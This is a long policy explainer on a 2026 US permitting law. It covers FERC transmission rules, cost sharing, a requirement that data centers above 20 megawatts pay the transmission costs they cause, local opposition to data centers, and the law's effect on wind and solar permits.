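| Connection queues | How grid operators speed up and automate their studies |
| Advanced technologies | When utilities must use better wires and sensors |
| Market access | How small generators and groups of home batteries sell into wholesale markets |
| Large loads | How to protect other ratepayers from the costs of data centers |

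FERC took almost three years to write Order 1920, from its first notice in July 2021 to the final rule in May 2024. It now has several rules of that kind to write at once. In *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, McCarthy (2026) says the main question is the sequence in which FERC tackles them.

The Act contains almost no funding, which Heatmap News contrasts with the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law. FERC can cope with this better than most agencies because it covers its costs with fees from the companies it regulates, though Congress still sets its budget. The substitute had a section on those fees.

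After FERC finishes a rule, grid operators must propose how they will comply, and FERC must approve each proposal. This process took more than a year for Order 1920. The first joint plans under the Act may therefore not appear until about 2030, and a line that takes another five to ten years would open between 2035 and 2040. Lines that developers have already designed could benefit from the new permits much earlier.

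### What states, landowners and utilities object to

Heatmap News' *Why Everyone Loves BAAJA’s Transmission Section* (2026) reflects the favorable mood among clean energy companies and environmental groups. But House members were still divided over transmission in May 2026, which threatened the wider permitting deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Electric Grid Expansion in Permitting Push Splits US Lawmakers* (2026). DiGangi's article on cost sharing also quoted a warning that the new rules were "going to make some folks uncomfortable".

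Under the law, states lose their veto over transmission lines. State regulators know the land and answer to the people who live on it, unlike FERC's five commissioners. Supporters point out that states still decide first and have a full year to do so. But a year is short for a contested line of several hundred miles, and a state commission that needs 14 months to review one properly could lose the case to FERC. The arrangement isn't new, since interstate gas pipelines have worked under federal approval since the 1930s and 1940s, but many people who live along pipelines would say it has not treated landowners well.

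Fair market value can be a poor deal for landowners because it doesn't include a family's attachment to a farm, and a high-voltage line doesn't supply electricity to the houses it passes. Developers can offer more than the legal minimum, and the good-faith requirement gives them a reason to talk to owners early, but owners have less bargaining power once the developer can go to court.

The objection about cost comes mostly from the right. In *Meaningful permitting reform that Republicans and Democrats can agree on*, written before the bill appeared, Alex Epstein, a commentator who defends fossil fuels, warned that transmission provisions force new costs on ratepayers, "usually to subsidize wind and solar". He would accept them only if they ensured the lowest possible cost of reliable power. Mark Christie, then a Republican commissioner at FERC, made a similar complaint when he voted against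 Order 1920.

Beneficiary pays is a good approach in principle, because customers who gain nothing from a line should not have to fund it. A state that opposes wind farms may still gain from cheap wind power. But planners estimate the benefits decades ahead, and customers must pay for the line whether or not those estimates come true. If State C's city in the example grew more slowly than expected, its residents would still owe $1.8 billion.

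Utilities also worry about losing business to competitors. In many states the local utility has a right of first refusal, which lets it build any new regional line in its territory before a competitor can bid. The November substitute included a section prohibiting this right. Utilities argue that bidding adds delay and that they know their own systems best. A 2019 study by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that winning bids averaged 40% below the planners' first estimates. But a company that competes for such projects paid for the study, and first estimates are not final costs, so the real saving is probably smaller.

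According to Roberts (2026), in *The federal permitting bill has been updated. What changed?*, the sponsors intended some of their November changes to address the utilities' objections. The transmission title still ended up stronger than before.

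## What do data centers above 20 megawatts have to pay?

Data centers of 20 megawatts or more will have to pay the transmission costs they cause, so that other customers don't. They are not paying yet, because FERC still has to write the rules. States still mainly regulate local wires and new power plants.

### What the rule covers

The cost-sharing rules for long transmission lines divide the cost among regions and states. The data center rule affects who pays within each state, both for those lines and for more local upgrades. It appears as section 2107, "Ratepayer protection", in the four sponsors' substitute amendment to H.R. 2347. According to Orrick, the enacted rule is meant to protect ratepayers from the cost of transmission service to "computational loads" on the interstate grid. The term covers data centers and presumably cryptocurrency mines, but apparently not a steel mill that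 draws as much power.

*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the September version, utilities would charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to cut other customers' transmission charges. The paper, from the consultancy Grid Strategies with support from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, estimates that data centers would pay $55 billion, which Edwards reports as a figure for the next decade. That is $35 billion more than they would pay under current policy, and nearly three times as much. The estimate predates the November substitute, and the actual amount will depend heavily on how FERC designs the rates.

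How FERC measures the 20 megawatts will determine whether some smaller sites are covered. A data center might request 40 megawatts from its utility, reach 25 on its busiest day and average 18 over the year. Heinrich's earlier bill on the subject, the GRID Savings Act, counted "total requested or peak demand" behind a single connection to the grid, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*. The site would be above 20 megawatts by that measure, but below it if FERC used average demand.

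Existing data centers may have to pay as well. The Act works through transmission rates, which apply to everyone who takes the service, whenever they connected, so FERC could readily include older sites. A connection fee would normally apply only to new customers. Among the states, Maryland exempts an existing site until it grows by more than 25 megawatts, while a New Jersey bill covers both new and existing data centers, according to Lutz (2026), in *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*.

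The costs fall into three groups:

- **Connection equipment**, such as the substation and the short line that join the site to the transmission grid. Heinrich's September fact sheet promised that data centers would pay "all of their associated transmission costs", according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, which should include this equipment where it is part of the transmission system.
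- **Wider grid upgrades**, such as a stronger line 50 miles away that the utility needs because of the new demand. These are the main target of the rule.
- **New power plants.** A transmission charge does not pay for these. Heinrich also said that data centers would pay "for the energy they use", but every customer with a meter already does that.

FERC enforces transmission rates mostly by approving or rejecting what utilities and grid operators file. It can also fine companies that break its rules, and customers can complain to it about an unfair rate. FERC may not finish its new rules until late 2028, and utilities will then need time to change their rates, so a data center that opens in 2027 will probably pay the old rates at first.

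### A 300-megawatt example

This example uses invented figures and leaves out taxes and upkeep. A 300-megawatt data center connects to a utility that serves one million households and many businesses. The utility spends $150 million on transmission upgrades for it, earns a 7% return and depreciates the equipment over 40 years. The first-year cost is $14.25 million, with $10.5 million in return and $3.75 million in depreciation. The yearly cost then falls as the equipment loses value on the utility's books.

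When the utility shares the cost among all its customers, households pay 40% of it, other businesses 55% and the data center 5%.

| Arrangement | Other customers pay in year 1 | Other customers pay in year 6 | Other customers pay over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers share the cost | $13.5 million | $12.3 million | $347 million |
| The data center pays it all | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The data center pays it all but closes after five years | $0 | $12.9 million | $297 million |

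Sharing the cost of one project adds $5.70 to the average household's bills in the first year, and a utility may have 20 such projects.

The early closure is almost as bad for other customers as sharing the cost from the start. After five years the utility has recovered only $18.75 million, and it will collect the remaining $131.25 million, plus 35 years of returns, from its remaining customers. Those customers would be safe if the data center had to pay the $131.25 million when it closed, or if it had paid the full $150 million in cash before construction, because the utility would then have no investment to recover. The loss would be much smaller if another large customer used the same equipment.

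A data center can pay for more than the upgrades. Suppose the utility's existing transmission grid costs $400 million a year, and other customers paid for all of it before the data center arrived.

| What the data center pays for in year 1 | Data center's payment | Other customers' payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the old grid and 5% of the upgrades | $20.7 million | $393.5 million |
| The upgrades only | $14.25 million | $400 million |
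| 5% of the old grid and all of the upgrades | $34.25 million | $380 million |

Other customers save $6.5 million when everyone shares all the costs, because the data center helps pay for the existing grid. They save nothing if the data center pays only for its upgrades. They save the most, $20 million, when it pays for its upgrades plus a normal share of the existing grid.

FERC has traditionally let a utility charge a transmission customer either the cost of its upgrades or the normal rate, whichever is higher, but not both. Goggin and colleagues call the September bill a major shift in transmission pricing. They describe data centers paying extra and everyone else paying less, which best fits charging data centers both. If FERC keeps its old approach, the rule will benefit households far less.

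### Where federal power stops

A data center that buys from its local utility is a retail customer, and states regulate retail sales. FERC can decide what the utility pays for transmission, but the state decides how the utility recovers that money. The Nicholas Institute, an environmental policy center at Duke University, points out that the state's authority includes dividing FERC-regulated costs among classes of retail customers.

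This means a state could undo part of the federal rule. If FERC set a high transmission charge for data centers, a state that wanted to attract them could give them a discount on local wires. Goggin and colleagues describe lower charges for other customers as a requirement of the September bill. Edwards, writing about the version that became law, reports only that states "could" use the revenue to reduce rates. Few state commissions would want to explain to voters why they hadn't reduced rates, but leaving the choice to states protects other customers less than a federal requirement would.

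The gap may be wider in the Southeast, where one company often owns both the power plants and the wires and sells electricity at a single bundled price. FERC has long left the transmission part of that price to the states, and the Supreme Court accepted this in *New York v. FERC* (2002). FERC also has little authority over rates in most of Texas, and it does not set rates for most cooperatives or city-owned utilities. Some of Virginia's cooperatives serve large data centers.

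Federal and state authority can conflict, as a dispute in California shows. Pacific Gas and Electric, the state's largest utility, proposed a tariff for large customers, and consumer groups objected to its terms. One of the main disputes was whether the state commission could decide who pays for certain transmission facilities, according to *A Tariff on Data Centers Could Help Them Pay Their Fair Share*. The Act clearly instructs FERC to act on transmission costs, which should help with such disputes, but it won't settle which wires count as transmission.

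### From the Energy Department to FERC

Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the same 20-megawatt threshold in a proposal he sent to FERC in October 2025. He asked the commission to write rules for connecting loads above that size to the transmission grid. FERC's standard connection rules for large power plants also start at 20 megawatts. The loads' operators would have paid for all the grid upgrades they required. Wright argued that connecting these loads was "squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction" and wanted faster connections for operators that agreed to cut their use when the grid was short of power, Latitude Media reports.

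In June 2026, FERC's commissioners unanimously declined to take over the connection process from the states, although they accepted that existing rules had fallen behind the growth of data centers. On 18 June they ordered the six grid operators they regulate to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones, according to Sen. Cindy Hyde-Smith's office. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the commission would also review individual agreements between utilities and big technology companies, which were arriving almost daily.

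When FERC issued the orders, Commissioner David LaCerte warned that it would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). But FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*.

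PJM had planned to cut off large loads in emergencies if they hadn't brought matching new generation to the grid. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, finding that the emergency cutoffs intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. In November PJM offered to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other grid operators proposed rules on flexible demand, customers that bring their own power supply, and making costs public, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

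The Act no longer lets FERC choose whether to address transmission costs. It also refers to the whole interstate grid, while the June orders covered only the regions with grid operators. Because the Act works through transmission prices, it stays mostly within a subject FERC already regulates, so it is less open than PJM's plan to the objection that it intrudes on state authority.

### What states already charge

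By the summer of 2026, 18 states had tariffs for data centers, according to Latitude Media. A tariff here is a utility's published rates and conditions. Under most of the new tariffs, the customer pays the extra costs it causes, provides financial security and accepts rules for leaving early, according to CoBank's *The state of large load rate design*.

The Act's threshold is low by comparison with most state rules and other federal bills.

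| Rule or proposal | Starts at | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The Act | 20 MW | Data centers pay the transmission costs they cause |
| Oregon law, 2025 | More than 20 MW | A separate class of rates for data centers |
| AEP Ohio tariff, 2025 | More than 25 MW | Payment for at least 85% of the power requested |
| New Jersey bill, 2026 | 50 MW | A tariff to shield other ratepayers |
| Texas law, 2025 | 75 MW | Financial commitments before connection |
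| House Ratepayer Protection Act, 2026 | 100 MW | States must consider making large loads pay for all upgrades |
| GRID Savings Act, 2026 | 150 MW | Federal rules for connecting large loads |

In states without a data center tariff, the Act will give ratepayers their first specific protection, at least for transmission. In other states, it mostly extends coverage to smaller data centers and adds a federal charge that a state can't waive to attract data centers away from its neighbors. The September bill also offered states a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", a set of further policies they could adopt. Because these policies are optional, they will have the most effect in states that were already willing to act.

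Some regulators had moved toward the Act's approach before it passed. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission* lists an order requiring Dominion, Virginia's main utility, to assign some transmission costs directly to data centers.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026, leading AI and cloud companies signed a pledge with the Trump administration to pay for the new power supply, delivery upgrades and supporting infrastructure that their data centers need, whether or not they use the electricity, according to Tiber Creek Group (2026). If the companies keep it, the pledge would protect other customers from more kinds of cost than the Act does, including those from the abandoned data center in the example above.

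But the pledge is voluntary and binds only the developers that signed it. Heinrich's GRID Savings Act would have required FERC to write clear rules on which upgrades very large users need and what they have to pay, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's summary, *GRID Savings Act*. He introduced the bill on 3 August, and eight weeks later the four sponsors announced BAAJA, which has its own data center rule.

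House members tried to turn the pledge into law through H.R. 9340, the *Ratepayer Protection Act*. A draft of the bill would have data centers pay "the full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade they need. However, state regulators would only have to consider this standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*. They could reject it after a hearing.

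| | The Act | The pledge | H.R. 9340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission upgrades | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Local distribution upgrades | Mainly left to states | Covered | Covered |
| New power plants | Mainly left to states | Covered | Covered |
| Legally binding | Yes, once FERC sets the rates | No | Only in states that adopt it |

Of the three, only the Act creates a legal duty that applies without a company's or state's agreement, but it covers the fewest costs.

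### How a data center might avoid the charge

A data center that generates all its own power and has no grid connection uses no transmission service, so it should owe nothing. That is fair with respect to grid costs, because it causes none. It is harder to set a fair charge for a 300-megawatt site with its own 290-megawatt gas plant and a grid connection for backup. On a normal day, the site takes 10 megawatts from the grid, which is below the 20-megawatt threshold. But if its plant fails on the hottest afternoon of the year, it may need all 300 from the grid, and the utility has to build enough capacity to supply them unless the data center agrees to shut down. A charge based on normal use would leave other customers paying for that backup capacity.

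FERC had already told PJM to write rules for data centers located beside power plants and to prevent those data centers from shifting costs to other customers. Texas goes further when a data center wants to take power directly from an existing plant. Its regulators must review the plan, and they can require the data center to shut down before an expected emergency or require the plant to provide replacement capacity, according to the law firm Butler Snow.

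A developer could try to avoid the charge by dividing a 57-megawatt campus into three 19-megawatt buildings, each with its own company and grid connection. A test that counts only the load behind a single connection, like the one in Heinrich's earlier bill, would miss all three. Splitting is much less useful for the largest projects. A 300-megawatt campus would need 16 separate connections to keep each below 20 megawatts, and the extra substations could easily cost more than the charge.

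FERC has dealt with similar behavior before. A 1978 law gives special treatment to renewable plants of up to 80 megawatts, so some developers divided big wind and solar farms into smaller ones. FERC responded by counting plants with the same owner as one if they stood within a mile of each other, and in 2020 it let opponents argue that plants up to ten miles apart should also count as one. It could adopt a similar rule for data centers. Indiana Michigan Power's tariff already applies to companies with 70 megawatts at one site or 150 megawatts across all their sites.

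**Qualifying as a communications business.** A follow-up bill from Schatz, S. 5848, would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 3 December, the same day Trump signed the Act. The House planned to vote on it, probably on 8 December, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026).

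Johnson, who opposes the Act, quotes an Earthjustice analysis suggesting that the exclusion could cover all cloud services and sites that run AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude, a much larger exemption than one for phone companies' switching centers. Earthjustice acknowledges that the effect is uncertain, but its concern is reasonable. The exclusion mentions "information services", which federal communications law defines broadly enough to include storing, processing and retrieving information over a network. Most of what a cloud data center does fits that definition, though a site that only trains AI models would have a weaker claim. If the House passes the bill without narrowing the wording, the companies that prompted the rule may have the strongest case for being exempt from it.

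### Projects that never open

A utility may have to start building years before a data center uses any power. If the developer cancels, other customers can end up paying for equipment that nobody needs. Charging data centers a higher transmission rate doesn't solve this, because the utility can't bill that rate to a data center that never opens.

Some states require a deposit or a bank guarantee before the utility starts work. Many set a minimum monthly payment, which a customer owes even if it uses less power than it requested. RMI, a clean energy research group, notes that minimum payments also encourage developers to be more careful about how much power they request.

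AEP Ohio's tariff requires new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they request for up to 12 years, and to pay a fee if they leave early. After regulators approved these terms in July 2025, data center requests in the utility's area fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the projects that dropped out were probably real and moved to another state, but many had likely existed only as applications.

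Minimum payments usually end too soon to cover the full cost of grid equipment. RMI found that the longest minimum contracts last 20 years, while most grid equipment lasts longer. In the example above, the utility would still have $75 million to recover after 20 years.

The Energy Department raised the same problem in a rare filing at FERC in October 2026. According to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, the department wanted PJM to be able to track whether each project opens on time or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that the responsible customers pay for new power plants. The Act should make this tracking easier. The amendment to H.R. 2347 has a section on collecting data about computational loads, and Edwards reports that utilities must separately report the electricity they sell to data centers. But FERC or the states will also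 need to require deposits or exit fees to protect customers from abandoned projects.

### Is the rule strong enough?

Consumer advocates have asked for something close to the Act's rule. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents households in utility cases, told state regulators in January 2026 that a large customer should pay for any investment the utility would not have made without that customer. In May the office made a similar argument to FERC, in a complaint about how PJM divides the cost of expanding the transmission grid (Maryland OPC, 2026). The Act gives the office much of what it wanted on payment. But the complaint also demanded that planners stop relying on speculative demand forecasts, which can lead to unneeded lines no matter who pays for them.

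The test of what a utility would have built anyway is also hard to apply when several data centers together create the need for a new line. Suppose a region can serve 1,000 more megawatts without one, and four data centers of 300 megawatts request service one after another. Only the fourth makes the line necessary, but charging its developer the whole cost seems unfair, since all four contribute equally to the need. Studying them together, as PJM now proposes, would allow FERC to divide the cost among all four.

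Utilities disagree about charging data centers directly. FirstEnergy, which serves customers from Ohio to New Jersey, asked FERC in June to make data centers pay for their transmission connections, using a method borrowed from gas pipelines (Howland, 2026, *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay*). Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore, commissioned a study, Concentric Energy Advisors' *The Risks of Cost Shifts in Serving Large Loads* (2026), which warned that charging large loads directly could have side effects. The second table in the example shows how costs can shift to other customers if a data center pays for upgrades instead of its share of the old grid. Exelon also has a commercial reason to dislike direct payment, since a utility earns no return on equipment that a customer bought in cash. The warning is still a good one, and FERC can address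 it by charging data centers for both the upgrades and their share of the old grid.

Technology companies say that big customers can lower everyone's rates. E3's *Tailored for Scale* (2025), a study funded by Amazon, argues that large loads bring opportunities for the grid as well as costs. This is true when a utility has spare capacity. But according to a memo published by CloudHQ, itself a data center developer, the benefit may disappear when serving a new customer requires upgrades that are expensive compared with the existing system. The Act covers those upgrades. A developer that chooses a site with spare capacity should cause few new costs and pay little extra, so the rule may also push data centers toward places where the grid can handle them.

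Developers' stronger complaint is that others may later use the upgrades they paid for without sharing the cost. Ruppel (2026) argues in *Data Centers Should Pay for Grid Upgrades, But Who Owns the Benefit?* that the principle that data centers should pay for their upgrades settles only "who writes the first check". If a data center pays $150 million for a line and a factory later uses a third of its capacity, it would be reasonable for the factory to pay back $50 million. Without a refund rule, every developer has a reason to wait for someone else to build first.

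Critics who call the rule too weak are right about power plants, because a transmission charge would not recover any increase in wholesale power prices. Suppose the new demand raises the wholesale price by $1 per megawatt-hour, and the other customers in the example buy all 25 million megawatt-hours they use each year at that price. They would pay $25 million more a year, well above the $14.25 million first-year cost of the upgrades. How much data centers have actually raised prices is disputed.

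## How far does the law help data centers get built?

The Act does little to speed up approval of a typical data center, which is on private land and needs few federal permits. It does much more for data centers on federal land. It also speeds up approval of the power lines, pipelines and power plants that supply data centers. Counties and cities can still reject a data center on private land, and many voters now want them to.

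In the table, direct help makes the data center itself easier to approve, while indirect help makes it easier to supply with power.

| Provision | Kind of help | How much it matters to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter NEPA reviews with firm deadlines | Direct | A lot on federal land, little on private land |
| Limits on NEPA lawsuits | Direct | A lot on federal land, little on private land |
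| Permit certainty | Direct | Mostly protects approvals on federal land from a later administration |
| Faster wetland permits and narrower state water reviews | Direct | Little, because many sites no longer need a full wetland permit |
| Wider federal power to approve transmission lines | Indirect | Potentially the most, but mainly in the 2030s |
| Faster studies for connecting power plants | Indirect | A moderate amount, and sooner than new lines |
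| Easier pipeline approvals | Indirect | A lot for sites with their own gas plants |

The Act also makes some things harder for developers. Large data centers will have to pay more for transmission, and local authorities will get federal technical assistance to assess proposed projects. Evergreen Action, a climate advocacy group that defends the bill, presents this assistance as a check on development in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). The assistance could help a small county with no engineer to question a developer's estimates of noise or water use. But the details remain unclear, according to *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026).

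### Why most data centers need few federal permits

A developer who buys farmland for a data center usually needs zoning approval from the county, a state air permit for the backup generators and an agreement with the local utility. None of these normally requires a NEPA review. Liu and colleagues report that the vast majority of data centers are on private land, where developers answer to state and local authorities.

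The federal permit most likely to affect such a site is the one the Army Corps of Engineers issues for filling wetlands and streams. Developers once considered it the most burdensome part of the process. But in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Sackett v. EPA* that the Clean Water Act protects only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a river, lake or other relatively permanent water. As a result, many wetlands lost federal protection, along with streams that flow only after rain.

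In *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026), POLITICO analyzed 95 Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026 and found at least 26 data centers under construction in sensitive streams and wetlands with streamlined permits. Dozens more, in states such as Texas, Utah and West Virginia, were being built without any wetland permit.

One streamlined option, the Corps's nationwide permit for commercial buildings, covers projects that destroy up to half an acre of wetlands or streams. The developer notifies the Corps and can usually start if it hears nothing within 45 days. The Corps seeks public comment when it writes the nationwide permit, but not on each project that uses it.

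Residents may therefore learn about a project too late to influence the federal decision. Near Canton, Ohio, the Corps issued the only required federal permit for an Amazon-backed data center in August 2025. Krista Meredith, who lives nearby, heard about the project the following winter, when construction equipment was already on the site. In Milam County, Texas, developers applied for a permit for a site of more than 600 acres for Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. They withdrew the application after the EPA told its staff to read the *Sackett* ruling even more narrowly, because they concluded that the site's wetlands no longer fell under federal law.

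POLITICO's figures are minimums, because a developer who decides that no permit is necessary may never contact the Corps, leaving no record to count. The figures also don't show what share of all data centers avoided a full permit. But they do show that the courts and the EPA had removed much of this obstacle before Congress acted.

The Act's limits on wetland reviews and lawsuits will mainly help the largest campuses, which may still destroy enough wetland to need an individual permit. The Act also narrows state water certification, but this matters only at those campuses and the few other sites that need a federal permit or license.

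A private data center that needs no federal review itself can still need federal approval for one part of the project, such as a power line across federal rangeland. The agency then has to study the line's environmental effects, but after the *Seven County* ruling it can probably leave out most of the data center's effects. The Act speeds up this review too.

### Data centers on federal land

A data center on federal land needs a lease or right-of-way, which requires a NEPA review and usually endangered species and historic preservation reviews. Nearly all of the Act's direct benefits therefore apply to such a project, including the firm deadlines and the limits on lawsuits.

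Few data centers are on federal land so far, and the Interior Department's appeals board suspended the approval of the first one, in Nevada. But the administration wants more. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which told agencies to offer suitable land and to look for ways to exempt data centers from NEPA. It mainly covers projects with more than 100 megawatts of new demand or at least $500 million in committed investment. The same month, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

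A later president can revoke an executive order. Trump's order revoked one by President Biden that had offered federal sites to AI developers on different terms. The Act is more durable because only Congress can repeal it, and permit certainty should make it harder for a future administration to cancel a data center's approval.

The effect could be large in states such as Utah, where the federal government owns most of the land. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026) predicts that the Act will speed up data centers there and make them harder to fight. Its example is the Northern Corridor Highway, a proposed road through public land in southern Utah that environmental groups had used NEPA to stop or pause. A group that made the same argument against a data center on similar land could now win its case without stopping construction.

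Federal land, which the Act has made easier to use, may also offer developers a way around local bans, and each new ban on private land makes it a little more attractive. In 1979 a federal appeals court held that a California county could not use its zoning rules to stop an oil company from drilling in a national forest under a federal lease. A data center developer with a federal lease could make a similar argument against a county moratorium. The state could still enforce its environmental laws, and the developer would still need electricity, water and roads, which often depend on local cooperation.

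In October 2026 the Wilderness Society, a land conservation group, called for a moratorium on data centers on public lands. It focused on the roughly half a billion acres that the Interior Department manages, about a fifth of the country, according to Heatmap News' *The Data Center Backlash Is Coming for Permitting Reform* (2026). In November the Senate passed the bill without Merkley and Wyden's proposed ban on data centers on public lands. The ban would have stopped few projects already under way, but it would have ruled out the one kind of site where the Act gives data centers substantial direct help.

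### Help through the power supply

A developer can often build a data center faster than a utility can connect it to the grid. An earlier permit doesn't help much if the finished building has to wait for electricity.

Suppose a company is choosing between private and federal land for a data center. Construction takes 24 months at either site. Approvals take 12 months on private land and 24 on federal land, and the grid connection takes 60 months from the day the company applies. These figures are invented.

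| What changes | Private site opens after | Federal site opens after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 months | 60 months |
| Federal approvals take 12 months instead of 24 | 60 months | 60 months |
| The grid connection takes 48 months instead of 60 | 48 months | 48 months |

A faster federal review saves no time here, because the building at the federal site would be ready after 36 months instead of 48 but would have no power until month 60. A faster grid connection saves a year at both sites. If the company builds its own power plant and finishes it along with the data center, the faster review cuts the federal site's opening time from 48 months to 36. The Act's direct help is therefore most useful to a data center on federal land with its own power plant.

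The Act's main indirect help for data centers is with transmission. Liu and colleagues cite experts who expect it to speed up construction of the lines that data centers need to connect to the grid. But lines proposed under the new rules may not open until 2035 or later, so a data center planned for 2028 will benefit only from existing lines upgraded with better wires and from new lines already designed.

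Gas pipelines can arrive sooner than transmission lines. Evergreen Action says permitting takes under three years for a gas pipeline and up to 17 for a transmission line. The law can therefore save pipeline companies less time, but it protects them from lawsuits, which makes gas supply more dependable. Evergreen Action also says developers have proposed about 90 gigawatts of power plants at data center sites. That is nearly half of the data center demand BloombergNEF forecasts for 2035, although developers will not build all of these plants.

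Kircher and Cha (2026), two academics who opposed the bill, argue in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that it would reduce the cost and delay of connecting data centers to the electricity grid and gas pipelines. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size is much less certain because data centers have to share new lines and plants with everyone else. A line that relieves congestion near a data center also serves nearby houses and factories, and nothing reserves the extra power for computing.

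### How strong is local opposition?

Americans have turned against data centers quickly. In an October 2026 poll by Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, 71% said they would oppose one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier (*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, Heatmap News, 2026). A Pew Research Center survey in September, which probably asked a somewhat different question, found that about three in five would not want a new one in their community.

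Voters acted on these views in the November elections. Kircher and Cha cite a 4 November count by the business news channel CNBC, in which 40 of 41 ballot measures went against data centers. The law scholars' later count, 46 of 47, may include more results or use a broader definition. Liu and colleagues report that the local measures that passed included at least 17 total bans, and several places will hold special elections on similar restrictions through early 2027.

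These votes don't represent the whole country, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. But the results were too lopsided for that alone to explain them. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states, including Georgia, Texas and New Mexico, had also campaigned on pausing development or on restrictions such as requiring data centers to use renewable energy. Most will need their legislatures' help to keep those promises.

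Local opposition also affects projects before any vote. Data Center Watch, a monitor run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counted at least 106 data centers that local opposition helped block or delay in the first half of 2026. They represented about $198 billion in planned investment. That total includes delayed projects that may still open, so it overstates how much investment the country has lost.

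### What states and counties can still do

Most of the powers that opponents use against data centers come from state and local law, and the Act leaves them largely intact.

| Power | Who normally holds it | What the Act changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, moratoriums and bans | Counties, cities and states | Nothing on private land |
| Water supply | States and local water utilities | Nothing |
| Tax breaks for data centers | States and local governments | Nothing |
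| Air permits for generators and on-site plants | State agencies | No major change |
| Retail electricity rates | State commissions | Adds a federal transmission charge |
| Water quality certification | States and some Tribes | Narrows what they can review and makes refusals harder |
| Approval of interstate power lines | States | Lets FERC override a refusal or a long delay |

A state that opposes data centers can therefore keep them out, but it may be unable to stop a transmission line that crosses its land to serve data centers in the next state. This could cause resentment in rural areas, where people would live beside the towers but get no tax revenue from the data centers.

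Opponents say they will keep using the powers they have. Mariel Nanasi leads New Energy Economy, a nonprofit fighting an Oracle data center project in New Mexico. "We still have the power to block many destructive projects," she told Liu and colleagues. Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club attorney who is helping to challenge gas plants for Meta's data center in Louisiana, said the challenge relies heavily on state laws. Some opponents think the Act could strengthen the backlash.

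Developers seem to recognize that a federal law won't solve their local problems. Amazon has stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about planned projects. Such agreements had given the industry a reputation for secret deals. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects companies to offer communities more visible benefits, such as paved roads, a school or hospital improvements. Paying for a school may cost a developer less than waiting a year for a hostile county board to change its mind.

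### Is the law really about data centers?

Huffman, who led the opposition in the House, argued that the bill was really "about" data centers and the energy infrastructure they need. The campaign website *No Dirty Data Center Deal* claimed that the American Petroleum Institute, an oil and gas trade group, supported the bill because it would speed up data centers that run on fossil fuels. Linking the bill to data centers was also politically useful in an election year. According to Heatmap News, a leaked transcript shows that opponents planned to make that link within hours of the bill's release.

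That plan doesn't make the claim false. Data centers are a major reason electricity demand is growing again, and the administration has strongly supported building them. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) also presents the Act as a major boost to the AI boom. Huffman was right if he meant only that data center growth made the bill more urgent.

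The law's contents don't support the claim that it was written mainly for data centers. Congress had worked on similar permitting and transmission changes for years, and the Act also covers hydropower dams, mines and public transit. Oil and gas companies would gain from easier drilling and pipelines no matter who bought their fuel, so their support doesn't show that data centers were the purpose. If Congress had written the bill mainly for data centers, it probably would have tried to override local zoning, which now blocks many of them, and would not have charged them more for transmission.

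Heatmap News also rejects the opposite claim, made by some supporters, that the bill would not help data centers at all. The evidence supports Heatmap's view. A data center on federal land gets a faster review and protection from a court order to stop work over a NEPA violation, and one on private land may get power sooner. Evergreen Action denies that the bill favors data centers, but it also argues that new transmission will let them connect to clean power instead of building gas plants. That argument holds only if the Act makes it easier for data centers to get electricity from the grid.

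## Can the administration still block wind and solar projects?

The administration can still refuse or stall a wind or solar project that lacks a permit, but the Act makes it much harder to stop a project that already has its permits. However, the Act exempts actions "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", and the protection could be weak if judges read those words broadly.

### What the administration did before the Act

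On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump halted new offshore wind leasing and told agencies to stop approving wind projects on land and at sea while they reviewed the policy. In July, the Interior Department began sending dozens of routine decisions on wind and solar projects to Secretary Doug Burgum's office. Three months later, the Bureau of Land Management canceled its joint review of Esmeralda 7, a group of seven solar farms planned for the Nevada desert, and left the developers to apply separately.

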